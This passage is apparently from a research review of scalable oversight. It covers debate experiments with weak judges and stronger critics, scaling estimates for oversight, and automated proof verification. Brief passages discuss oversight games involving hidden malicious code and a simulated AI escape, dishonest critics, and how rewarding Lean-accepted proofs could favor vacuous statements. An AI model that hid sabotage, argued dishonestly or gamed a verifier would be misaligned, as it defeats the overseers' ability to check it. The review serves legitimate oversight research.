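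*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question with stronger model debaters. Model judges were right 76 percent of the time with debate, 54 percent with consultancy and 48 percent with no help, which is about the same as guessing. Human judges scored 88, 78 and 60 percent respectively. When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of several arguments, judges became more accurate with debate and less accurate with consultancy. But a model judge with access to the whole story scored 92.5 percent, so debate was only a partial substitute for reading it.

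Kenton and colleagues compared nine tasks, and in six of them the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But on the six tasks with nothing hidden, debate gave judges little or no advantage over answering alone. Consultancy was also easy to beat, because the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. In the cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen, judges were about equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong.

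### A critic who may agree

These experiments left it unclear whether a critic can help a judge that sees the whole problem but reasons less well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested this. One model, the proposer, solved a problem. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed with the answer, and both sides argued for two rounds. A weaker judge read the problem, the answer and the arguments and decided whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic, so no model had to argue for an answer it had not chosen.

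The tasks were 976 programming problems, with hidden tests to check the solutions, and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 collection. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second and apply it exactly to a new grid.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If three quarters of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer is right 75 percent of the time but has a macro-F1 of 43 percent.

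In the table, false acceptances are a share of all answers, and the gain is in percentage points of macro-F1.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Tasks | Gain over consultancy | False acceptances, consultancy | False acceptances, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 18.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 27.7% | 18.5% |
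| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 13.3% | 14.9% |

Three pairs gained a lot from debate. The differences in the other two could easily be due to chance, although the study could have missed gains of less than about 3 to 5 points.

Where debate helped, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and false rejections also fell slightly. Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptances more harmful in training because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning.

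The judges still accepted many wrong answers. About 26 percent of Qwen3.5-122B's answers were wrong, which implies that its judge went from accepting roughly six in ten wrong answers to accepting one in three. Opus 4.5 still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers it judged.

### One input in place of a search

One programming problem shows how a critic can save the judge a search. A program receives two numbers, *n* and *s*, and must arrange *n* points in a tree, where every point except the root has a parent. Each point's size is the number of points below it plus one for itself, and the sizes must add up to *s*. If no such tree exists, the program must print "No". With *n* up to 100,000 and *s* up to 10 billion, there are about 10¹⁵ possible inputs.

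Without a critic, the judge traced the three sample inputs and one easy case, found no error and accepted the program. But the program's test for impossible sums was wrong. It rejected only sums below *n*, whereas the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, because the root has size *n* and each of the other *n* − 1 points has size at least 1.

In the debate, the judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The program printed "Yes" and a tree whose sizes were 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5 instead of 3. The judge could reject the program from that sum alone, without understanding the rest of the code or noticing that for *n* = 3 and *s* = 6 the program makes the third point its own parent.

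Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a plainer account of the study, credit the critic with pointing out the bound and giving a failing case. In the full transcript, however, the critic had officially approved the program. While defending that approval, it worked out the 2*n* − 1 bound in notes that ended up in its message, and saw that the program might accept the impossible input *n* = 2, *s* = 2. It kept defending the program because it had been instructed to stick to its position. The judge made its own test from the bound and marked both the program and the critic wrong. The critic therefore gave the judge a useful lead despite reaching the wrong verdict.

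### Objections without a test

A critic may be right that a method cannot work in general, yet be unable to name an input on which it fails. In the main programming experiments, such an objection was not enough to reject a program. The judge's instructions required a specific input with a traced wrong output, and favored acceptance when in doubt. This protects correct programs from vague criticism, but it also lets a flawed program pass if nobody finds a failing input.

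In one of the puzzles, the critic applied a similar standard to its own objection. Opus 4.6 had proposed a grid of 400 cells that contained the starting grid twice, in opposite corners. The critic noticed that an example of the same size had no second copy, but it dropped the objection because it could not say which cells should change. It approved the grid, which had 165 wrong cells. The judge, Opus 4.5, reconsidered the second copy, found that the starting grid appeared only once in each of the five examples, and rejected the answer with 70 percent confidence.

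Like the argument that settles a chess fortress, the judge's reason replaces a long reconstruction with a short check of a general feature. But the fortress argument follows from the rules of chess, whereas five examples can only suggest a rule, so the judge was right not to be certain.

A critic can also invent a test. On the programming problems, critics wrongly objected to 3.0 to 10.7 percent of all answers, compared with 0.8 to 1.7 percent on the puzzles. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false account of what a program does is easier to make plausible than a false rule for a puzzle with several worked examples. One critic traced a correct program but skipped a step that lowered a counter and reported an output of −1 when the program printed 3. After the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated its trace.

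Judges made this kind of mistake too. One judge rejected a correct program that the proposer and critic had both approved, claiming that it would overwrite the last item in a list. The line just before the supposed error prevents the overwrite. The instruction to construct an independent counterexample seems to have encouraged invented errors like this one.

A failing input therefore lets a reviewer confirm an error with little compute only if the reviewer works through it correctly. These judges traced programs by reading them, but a computer could have run the programs on each disputed input to show whether they failed. Where no computer can do this, a reviewer can at least separate searching for errors from confirming each one, as some proof-grading systems do.

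### What makes a critic useful

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when both the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge tests the critic's claims instead of just accepting or summarizing them.

The results fit the condition on the critic's accuracy. Judging alone, gpt-oss-20B misjudged 16.7 percent of answers. Its critic, the larger gpt-oss-120B, misjudged 20.3 percent, so the judge had little to gain by following it. For Qwen3-4B, the critic's macro-F1 was only 0.7 points higher than the judge's. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was clearly better than the judge, and with its help the judge's macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's.

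In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, but debate made no difference in two of the pairs, so this ability alone was not enough for debate to help.

Elasky and colleagues got more direct evidence by giving the Qwen3.5-122B transcripts to a judge of the same size instead of the 35B one. With the larger judge, macro-F1 rose from 69.2 to 80.5 percent under consultancy, but only from 83.3 to 83.7 percent under debate. The gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to about 3 because the stronger judge could find many of the errors alone.

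The condition that the judge must test claims has weaker support. Claude Opus reviewed samples of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had done its own checking. In the pairs where debate helped, judges had done their own checking in at least 88 percent of the sampled verdicts under both consultancy and debate. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 82 percent under consultancy to 31 percent under debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67 to 53 percent. No person checked Claude's labels. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairs, so the study cannot show whether more checking by those judges would have helped.

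Elasky and colleagues' example of this failure is also poor. It involves a program that must find how many points on a grid to block so that no unblocked point within distance *n* of the center connects to one farther away. They say the critic gave a correct counterexample for *n* = 0 and the judge ignored it. But the transcript shows that the program handles *n* = 0 correctly and that the critic was describing a different program, so the judge was right to reject the critic's description of the code.

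The submitted program was still wrong. The judge missed the error because it used the proposer's formula to calculate the expected answers for its tests. For *n* = 10, the formula gave 64, but the right answer is 56.

A better critic could have made the error easy to check by using *n* = 4, for which the program prints 16. There are 20 pairs of neighboring points, none sharing a point, with one point inside the circle and one outside. At least one point in each pair must be blocked, so 16 blocked points cannot be enough. A judge could confirm this by going through a list of the 20 pairs, without knowing the general formula.

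### One critique or several rounds

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairs where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that removing the later speeches made no measurable difference to macro-F1, and the judge reached the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time. Kenton and colleagues had also found that reducing debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect.

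Qwen3.5-122B and its judge used about 30,600 tokens per problem for one critique and a verdict, compared with 60,300 for a full debate and 38,000 for consultancy. A single critique used fewer tokens than a longer defense by the proposer and was more useful. Adding a second consultant, who solved the problem separately and defended that solution, did not reliably help, and it lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points when Qwen3-4B was the judge.

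Extra rounds may have added so little here because later rounds narrow a dispute, and an objection that already names a failing input needs no narrowing. They could matter more for arguments whose errors take several steps to isolate. Elasky and colleagues also leave open whether rebuttals would be useful in training.

### How far the results reach

Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, and the size of debate's gain over consultancy depends on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions that did not demand skepticism, the gain for Qwen3.5-122B and its 35B judge fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, because the judge did better under consultancy while its performance in debate barely changed. With the simpler instructions and the larger judge, the gain was 1.9 points and could have been chance.

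The proposers in the study made honest attempts, and the critics succeeded by judging those attempts correctly. A dishonest critic could approve a flawed answer or invent a convincing counterexample to a sound one, so the judge's own checks would matter much more.

The tasks also had answers that a program could check, which let Elasky and colleagues count the judges' mistakes. But checkable answers favored critics, because a wrong program must fail on at least one input. A poor research plan may have no comparable failing case that a judge can check in a few steps. In small trials on mathematics problems, critics approved arguments too easily. One endorsed a wrong answer of 300 after checking the arithmetic but not how the proposer had interpreted the problem. Another approved a correct answer without verifying the step it depended on.

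Even automatic tests can be wrong. In an earlier experiment by members of the same team, judges in debates accepted 90 percent of the programs that failed the tests, compared with 30 percent for judges who saw only the program. The team traced this to faulty tests and unclear instructions. An automated review later flagged problems in 57 percent of the 1,140 tasks. One task was to produce a series covering every day in a range, including both ends. January 1 to January 10 should give ten dates, but the test was written to expect nine.

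### Larger gaps in strength

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how the success of oversight changes as the overseen model becomes stronger than its overseer. They had models play four games. In debate, the overseer judges two debaters. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them. The other two games involve finding hidden malicious behavior in a program and stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated story.

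Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and fitted lines relating this ability to success in each game. For an overseer rated 400 points below the model it oversees, the estimated chance of success was 51.7 percent in debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in the program game and 9.4 percent in the escape game. The chances fell further with larger gaps. The debate figure is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

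These estimates already allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step must succeed. If each of three steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, all three succeed only 51 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best overall chance of success.

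The exact percentages depend on the fitted lines, older models and simplified games. The reasons for failure also differed. On one set of debate questions, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no harder to judge. In the program game, stronger models won more often because more of their hidden changes worked, not because they concealed them better.

With help from a stronger critic, a model can sometimes judge answers to problems it usually can't solve. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 percent of the puzzles alone, compared with 62.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as its critic, Gemini 3 Flash correctly judged 91.7 percent of the answers. A judge may be able to reject a wrong answer from one cell that contradicts the examples, without finding the hidden rule needed to solve the puzzle.

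## Grading long mathematical proofs

A mathematical proof can contain a step that does not follow from the steps before it, even when the theorem is true and nearly every sentence of the proof is correct. To reject the proof, a reviewer has to find that step, because there is often no equivalent of the input on which a wrong program fails or the wrong cell in a puzzle grid.

### Flawed proofs that model graders passed

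*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models grade university-level proofs. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for 272 problems in ten subjects. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours scoring the proofs from 0 to 1, and seven models then graded them too. A score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass.

The experts passed 67.7 percent of the proofs. Of the proofs they failed, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0 percent and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8 percent, though newer models have since replaced both. A grader's overall pass rate is a poor measure of its accuracy because wrongly passed proofs can offset wrongly failed ones. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2 percent of all proofs, closer to the experts' rate than any other model, but it passed 39.6 percent of the flawed proofs and failed 12.3 percent of the sound ones.

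Many of the flawed proofs had the right structure and only a few fatal gaps. One such gap comes from confusing two kinds of convergence. For *x* from 0 up to but not including 1, the functions *x*, *x*², *x*³ and so on shrink toward 0 at each fixed *x*. They don't all shrink together, because every power is still above 0.9 when *x* is close enough to 1. A proof may correctly show that functions shrink at each point and correctly state a theorem about functions that shrink together, but then apply the theorem where it does not hold. In another case, a model assumed that a graph was finite so that its proof by induction would end, although the problem was about arbitrary graphs.

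The graders were too lenient in some fields and too strict in others. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs an average of 0.36 points higher than the experts did. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored them about 0.15 points lower, apparently because the experts allowed proofs to skip routine steps. Telling the graders to be stricter would have made some of their mistakes worse.

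Gonzalez and colleagues also tried grading instructions written for the particular course. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's scores and the experts' was 0.67 with these instructions and 0.69 with general ones. However, the experts had graded by the general standard, so this does not show whether course-specific instructions help when everyone uses them.

### A marking scheme that misled the grader

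Competition graders normally work from a marking scheme, which lists the parts of a correct proof and the points for each. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a scheme helps a model grade proofs. They took six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, chose target grades between 0 and 7, and planted errors in correct solutions to match those grades. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions. The models graded each solution twice, once with a reference solution and the marking scheme, and once with neither.

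Human graders gave one of the geometry solutions 2 points out of 7. Kimi-K2.5 gave it 7 points in all 16 attempts with the scheme and 1.94 points on average without it.

The scheme offered points for proving that a certain point is the center of the circle through three others, and the model awarded all of them. Without the scheme, the model objected to the steps meant to prove this. According to the model, the solution gave no proof that one shape was a trapezoid, treated another as a rectangle when it generally is not one, and included an unclear argument about a perpendicular bisector. These objections may not match the errors that human graders marked down, but they show that the model could examine the argument critically without the scheme.

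The grading scheme made GPT-5 mini's grading less accurate on a problem about sharing cupcakes. The solution should have linked people to groups of neighboring cupcakes, but it linked them to single cupcakes. It then used Hall's theorem, which gives the condition for matching every person with a different item. Because the links were wrong, applying the theorem proved nothing about the problem, and human graders gave the solution 0 points. With the scheme, GPT-5 mini recognized that the links were wrong but still gave partial credit for using Hall's theorem. It awarded 5.62 points on average with the scheme and 0.75 without it.

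Ospanov and colleagues attribute this to the different judgments each format requires. A marking scheme splits the grade into separate decisions, each based on a description of part of the correct proof. A wrong proof that uses the right theorems in the right order closely resembles those descriptions, so a weak grader can award points for the resemblance without checking whether a later step depends on an earlier mistake. Being told that a part is worth three points may also encourage the grader to start from three and deduct a little. Without the scheme, the grader has to give one grade for the whole argument, so a fatal error near the start counts against everything that follows.

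They picked this case and five others because the gaps were the largest. Across 14 models, the scheme improved agreement with the experts on average, but it reduced agreement for Kimi-K2.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B, which Ospanov and colleagues class as smaller models. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No model reached 0.70 with the scheme, and the best score without it was 0.53.

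Grading each solution repeatedly with the same model did not make the grades more accurate. Gemini 3 Pro's 16 attempts agreed with one another on 38 of the 48 solutions, and their majority grade was about as far from the experts' grade as a single attempt's was. In one induction proof, an index was off by one. The experts gave the proof 5 points, but Gemini treated the mistake as a typo and gave 7 on every attempt.

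Ospanov and colleagues got better results by asking Gemini to write the best defense of each grade from 0 to 7 and then rate how well each defense fit the solution. Agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63. Defending a high grade for the cupcake proof required claiming that the author had quietly corrected the wrong links, and the model rated that defense poorly. Part of the improvement may come from the tie-breaking rule, which chose the lower grade when two defenses tied. This rule suits a grader that is usually too generous, and the rule alone produced the correct 5 points for the induction proof.

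### Proposing errors and judging them separately

Even for people, an error can be hard to find but easy to confirm. One solution in Hard2Verify, a collection of competition proofs that experts had checked step by step, concerns a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution claims that every cut must then run all the way across. This is false. If a square is cut into a top and a bottom half, and only the bottom half is then cut into two squares, the vertical cut stops in the middle of the original square, yet no three rectangles share a corner. This counterexample is easy to check, but the experts had marked the solution as correct.

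Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, found this mistake when they rechecked the collection. Their method, OSVerify, assigns finding errors and confirming them to separate model calls:

1. A model splits the solution into two parts at a natural boundary, then splits each part again unless it is already simple enough. With the whole solution included, this gives up to seven pieces.
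2. For each piece, a model called the proposer reads the problem and the full solution but concentrates on that piece. It lists possible errors, says where each one is, and explains why it would break the proof.
3. A validator receives the problem, the solution and one proposed error. It decides whether the error is imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution.
4. The validator judges each proposed error 16 times. The solution's score is the largest number of "serious" votes that any one error received.
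5. OSVerify rejects the solution if this score reaches a chosen threshold.

If three proposed errors receive 1, 4 and 15 votes, the score is 15. Using the highest vote count instead of the average makes sense because one serious error is enough to break a proof.

Nie and colleagues compared the two kinds of judgment using AUROC. For whole solutions, this is the probability that a randomly chosen invalid solution gets a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen valid one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. GPT-OSS-120B had an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole solutions to research-level problems, and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors in those solutions, separating serious errors from minor or imaginary ones.

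These two figures are not strictly comparable, because people decided which solutions were valid for the first, while another model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which errors were serious for the second. The second figure also leaves out the work of finding the errors. Still, the figures support the idea that a model can judge a specific objection much more reliably than a whole proof.

### What the filter saves

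OSVerify is meant for a situation in which AI systems produce many solutions, few are valid, and experts read whatever passes. Nie and colleagues therefore limit false rejections, so that the filter rarely discards a valid solution, and then try to reject as many invalid ones as possible. If a share *p* of the solutions is valid, and the filter rejects a share *R* of the invalid ones and *F* of the valid ones, the experts must read

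1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *R*) / (*p*(1 − *F*))

solutions for each valid one they find.

One test used 58 invalid and 50 valid solutions to problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. Each method was limited to about 128,000 tokens per solution and could reject at most 5 percent of the valid solutions. Repeated votes on the whole solution rejected 41.4 percent of the invalid ones. OSVerify rejected 86.2 percent, and 94.8 percent after Nie and colleagues trained the validator on 1,687 examples of proposed errors.

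If one solution in 20 is valid and each method wrongly rejects as many valid solutions as it is allowed to, experts who rely on repeated votes would read about 12.7 solutions for each valid one. They would read 3.8 with OSVerify and 2.0 with the trained validator.

These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each method's threshold using the same solutions they tested it on. In a more realistic test, they set the thresholds using 100 other valid solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions (77.6 percent) and 2 of the 50 valid ones. Voting rejected no solutions, because at least two of the 100 valid solutions had received all 16 votes for rejection, so no threshold was strict enough to meet the target.

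The Putnam test may also have been easier than it looks. Its valid solutions were official ones and its invalid ones came from language models, so a validator could have learned to tell them apart partly by style. Training helped much less elsewhere. With a 5 percent limit on false rejections, it raised the share of invalid solutions rejected from 58.0 to 62.3 percent on the research-level problems. On Hard2Verify, where models wrote all the solutions, the share fell from 84.7 to 83.2 percent. Even without training, OSVerify rejected more invalid solutions than voting, which rejected 35.9 percent on the research-level problems and 69.2 percent on Hard2Verify.

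A limit on false rejections makes sense when experts will read the solutions that pass. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) consider a verifier that checks each step while a model is still writing its argument. They limit false acceptances more strictly, because the model can build on a false step once it is accepted, whereas it usually only has to try again when a sound step is rejected. They also show that allowing one more false acceptance while the verifier learns can sometimes prevent arbitrarily many false rejections.

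### Why more votes stop helping

Taking many votes from a grader reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct the grader's consistent errors. Suppose a grader rejects a certain flawed proof 30 percent of the time and a sound but tersely written one 40 percent of the time. Over hundreds of votes, the rejection rates will settle near those figures, and any threshold low enough to reject the flawed proof will also reject the sound one.

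This is roughly what happened in the Putnam test. When Nie and colleagues raised the number of votes on each whole solution from 16 to 64, the share of invalid solutions rejected fell from 41.4 to 39.7 percent, a difference of one solution. On the research-level problems, the share stayed at 35.6 percent.

Rejecting a solution after a single negative vote does not solve the problem either. With 16 votes, this rule rejected more than 10 percent of the valid solutions to both the Putnam and the research-level problems, exceeding even the loosest limit in the study.

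The results of voting on proposed errors also level off as votes are added, but they settle on better answers. Extra votes help most when the limit on false rejections is strict. With no false rejections allowed on the research-level problems, going from 10 to 30 votes per error raised the share of invalid solutions rejected from 38.7 to 56.5 percent. An unlucky vote count for one valid solution can raise the threshold for all the others, and more votes make this less likely.

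### Errors that nobody proposes

If the proposer finds nothing wrong with a solution, OSVerify gives the solution a score of zero and lets it pass. The validator never looks for errors itself. If the proposer missed every serious error in 15 percent of invalid solutions, even a perfect validator could reject only 85 percent of all invalid solutions.

Nie and colleagues think this limit explains the results on Hard2Verify. The share of invalid solutions rejected stayed at 84.7 percent when the permitted share of false rejections rose from 5 to 10 percent, and training the validator did not increase the share of invalid solutions rejected.

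Splitting a solution into smaller pieces helps the proposer find more errors, but most of the benefit came from the first two rounds of splitting. Small pieces also hide some errors. For example, if a problem asks for the exact minimum and a proof only establishes a lower bound, every sentence may be true, but the proof still needs to show that the bound can be attained. OSVerify therefore checks for incomplete answers only when it examines the whole solution.

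Searching a proof for possible errors takes about as much compute as judging them. Nie and colleagues estimate that OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per solution on Hard2Verify, with 95,000 for splitting the solution and proposing errors and 92,000 for validating them. The individual calls were short. For each vote, a validator read about 4,600 tokens and wrote about 1,400. A reviewer with a small per-call budget could make these judgments, provided that someone supplies the compute for the search and for many calls.

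With stronger models, the same method found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues examined, each presenting a solution to a central problem in some area of mathematics. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the papers' main conclusions held after corrections. The method can therefore find errors that the authors' own models missed, but nobody knows how many others remained. The tests also did not include authors who deliberately hid their errors, as the liar does in an obfuscated argument.

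### The price of checking every step

A system can require a justification for every step, rather than look for errors, and accept an answer only if every step passes. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, measured the overhead of this approach with open-weight models. Their system rewrites an answer as a chain of steps, each supported by a computation, a citation or a fact from the problem. Model judges check the steps, and the system either certifies the answer or gives none.

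The table gives the results for their strongest configuration. Coverage is the share of attempts that the system certified, and precision is the share of certified answers that were right.

| Problems | First answers that were right | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.3% | 35.0% | 87.6% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 48.9% | 21.1% | 94.7% |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 96.7% | 86.7% | 98.5% |

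Certified answers were much more reliable than first answers on the two harder sets, but most attempts on those sets ended without one, many because the system failed before reaching a decision. On AIME, 69 of the 90 attempts ended in execution errors and two in a recorded decision to decline, so precision there was measured on only 19 certified answers. On the easy set, checking raised precision by less than two percentage points and left 13 percent of attempts without a certified answer.

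On GPQA, the system used about 71,600 input tokens and 44,800 output tokens per question. A plain attempt at an answer used about 800 input tokens and 5,300 output tokens. A model could therefore make about eight plain attempts with the same number of output tokens, or 19 with the same total number of tokens.

Gupta and colleagues compared the step-checking system with voting over eight plain attempts, which keeps an answer only when enough attempts agree. Voting also answered 35 percent of the questions, and 82.9 percent of its answers were right. Step checking was ahead by 4.8 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 8.2 points behind to 18.5 points ahead, so the study does not show which method is better at this budget. With 30 attempts, voting used 1.57 times as many tokens as step checking, answered 41 percent of the questions, and was right on 92.7 percent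 of those.

Some of the money for step checking went to questions where no step was checked. In a separate run on 100 questions with a weaker configuration, 88 questions reached a result. The system declined 52 of those because a model had failed to write the answer in the required form, and no judge saw a step. A user who takes "declined" to mean "the judges found a mistake" would usually be wrong.

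A right answer can also come with a bad proof. Gupta and colleagues had other models audit the 105 certified GPQA arguments without the answer key, and they accepted 61.0 to 67.6 percent, depending on how the researchers combined the verdicts. In 25 cases the answer was right but the main auditor rejected the argument. Some of these rejections may be mistakes, since the auditors saw a shortened version of each argument and no person checked their verdicts.

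Proofs have no final answers to compare, so reviewers can instead vote on whether the whole proof is correct. This takes less compute than checking its steps, but the gains from voting leveled off early in the tests of OSVerify.

### Rewriting a proof so that each part stands alone

A step is hard to check if the reviewer must search earlier pages for what it assumes. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite the proof before checking it. The new version is still in ordinary mathematical language, but it is divided into modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them, and lists the other modules whose conclusions it uses. These dependencies must not be circular, so no claim can support itself.

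A model then checks one module at a time, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. If every module passes, the whole proof is correct. Another model call collects the reported errors and decides which are serious, because a typo is no reason to reject a proof. The system can repeat the whole process several times and reject the proof if any run finds a serious error.

In one proof, for example, an early result shows that a set *S* of numbers cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma uses this result as if it meant that all nonzero numbers in *S* have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the early result but not the later claim. In a long proof, many sentences separate the two statements, and a reader may remember the early one as stronger than it was. In the rewritten version, the early result appears next to the lemma that uses it, and the model detected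 the mismatch.

If the modules stay short and each uses only a few others, the amount of text in one check does not grow with the length of the proof. Barkallah and colleagues found this on Hard2Verify, where checks stayed about the same size for longer proofs. The number of checks and the total compute still grow, but a reviewer with a fixed compute limit per call can check a proof of any length this way.

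The method found about as many errors on Hard2Verify as a model that read whole proofs, roughly 90 percent after eight runs, and wrongly flagged 28 percent fewer correct steps. Referees had identified 24 errors in another set of 16 proofs of research-level problems. A single run of the method found about 16 of them, compared with about 13 for a model reading the whole proof, but this is a small difference on a small set. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, the method still missed about 40 percent of the known errors after eight runs.

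Nie and colleagues combined the two approaches by sending the errors this method found to their validator. With at most 5 percent false rejections, the combination rejected 94.4 percent of the invalid solutions in Hard2Verify, compared with 84.7 percent for OSVerify alone. The modules therefore seem to help a model find errors that OSVerify's own proposer missed.

When a model rewrites a proof, it may repair a gap, so that the check passes a proof the author never wrote, or introduce an error, so that the check rejects a sound one. Barkallah and colleagues have a model compare the rewritten proof with the original and correct any differences. Without this comparison, the results were worse, but still better than those from reading the original proof directly.

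### Formal proof in Lean

Formal proof removes the need to trust a model's reading of each step. In a language such as Lean, the author writes definitions, statements and proofs in unambiguous notation, and a program checks every inference against fixed rules. Lean would reject the step from "not both a number and its negative" to "all the same sign", because the second doesn't follow from the first. The author would have to try to prove the missing claim and would discover that it is false.

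Checking a step takes little computation, so the program checks every one. It therefore catches a single false step among a million, which a reviewer who samples steps at random could miss. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds.

When Lean checks a proof, the work moves to writing the formal version. An author must spell out steps that mathematicians normally skip, and first define any object that Lean's libraries lack. Barkallah and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that formalizing research mathematics can take experts months or years, even with substantial help from AI. Such estimates go out of date quickly as AI systems take over more of this writing.

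Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement says what people think it says. Gupta and colleagues point out that anyone who uses Lean to check their system's arguments would have to compare its statements with the original problems. A single symbol can make the difference. The theorem that there is always a larger prime looks like this in Lean:

`∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p`

It says that for every natural number *n* there is a number *p* that is larger than *n* and prime. Suppose the author writes an arrow in place of the "and" sign:

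`∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p, n < p → Nat.Prime p`

The statement now requires only that some *p* be prime *if* it is larger than *n*. Choosing *p* = 0 proves this, because 0 is never larger than *n* and the condition never applies. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but it would establish nothing about primes. Rewarding a model for every proof Lean accepts would therefore favor the second statement.

Comparing a statement with its intended meaning is usually far less work than checking the proof, and the work doesn't grow with the proof's length. It can still require an expert, because the reviewer must also read the definitions the statement depends on. In one of the research-level proofs that Barkallah and colleagues used, referees objected that the author had defined a central object incorrectly. Lean would have accepted that definition if it was properly formed, and would then have checked a proof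 about a different object from the one intended.
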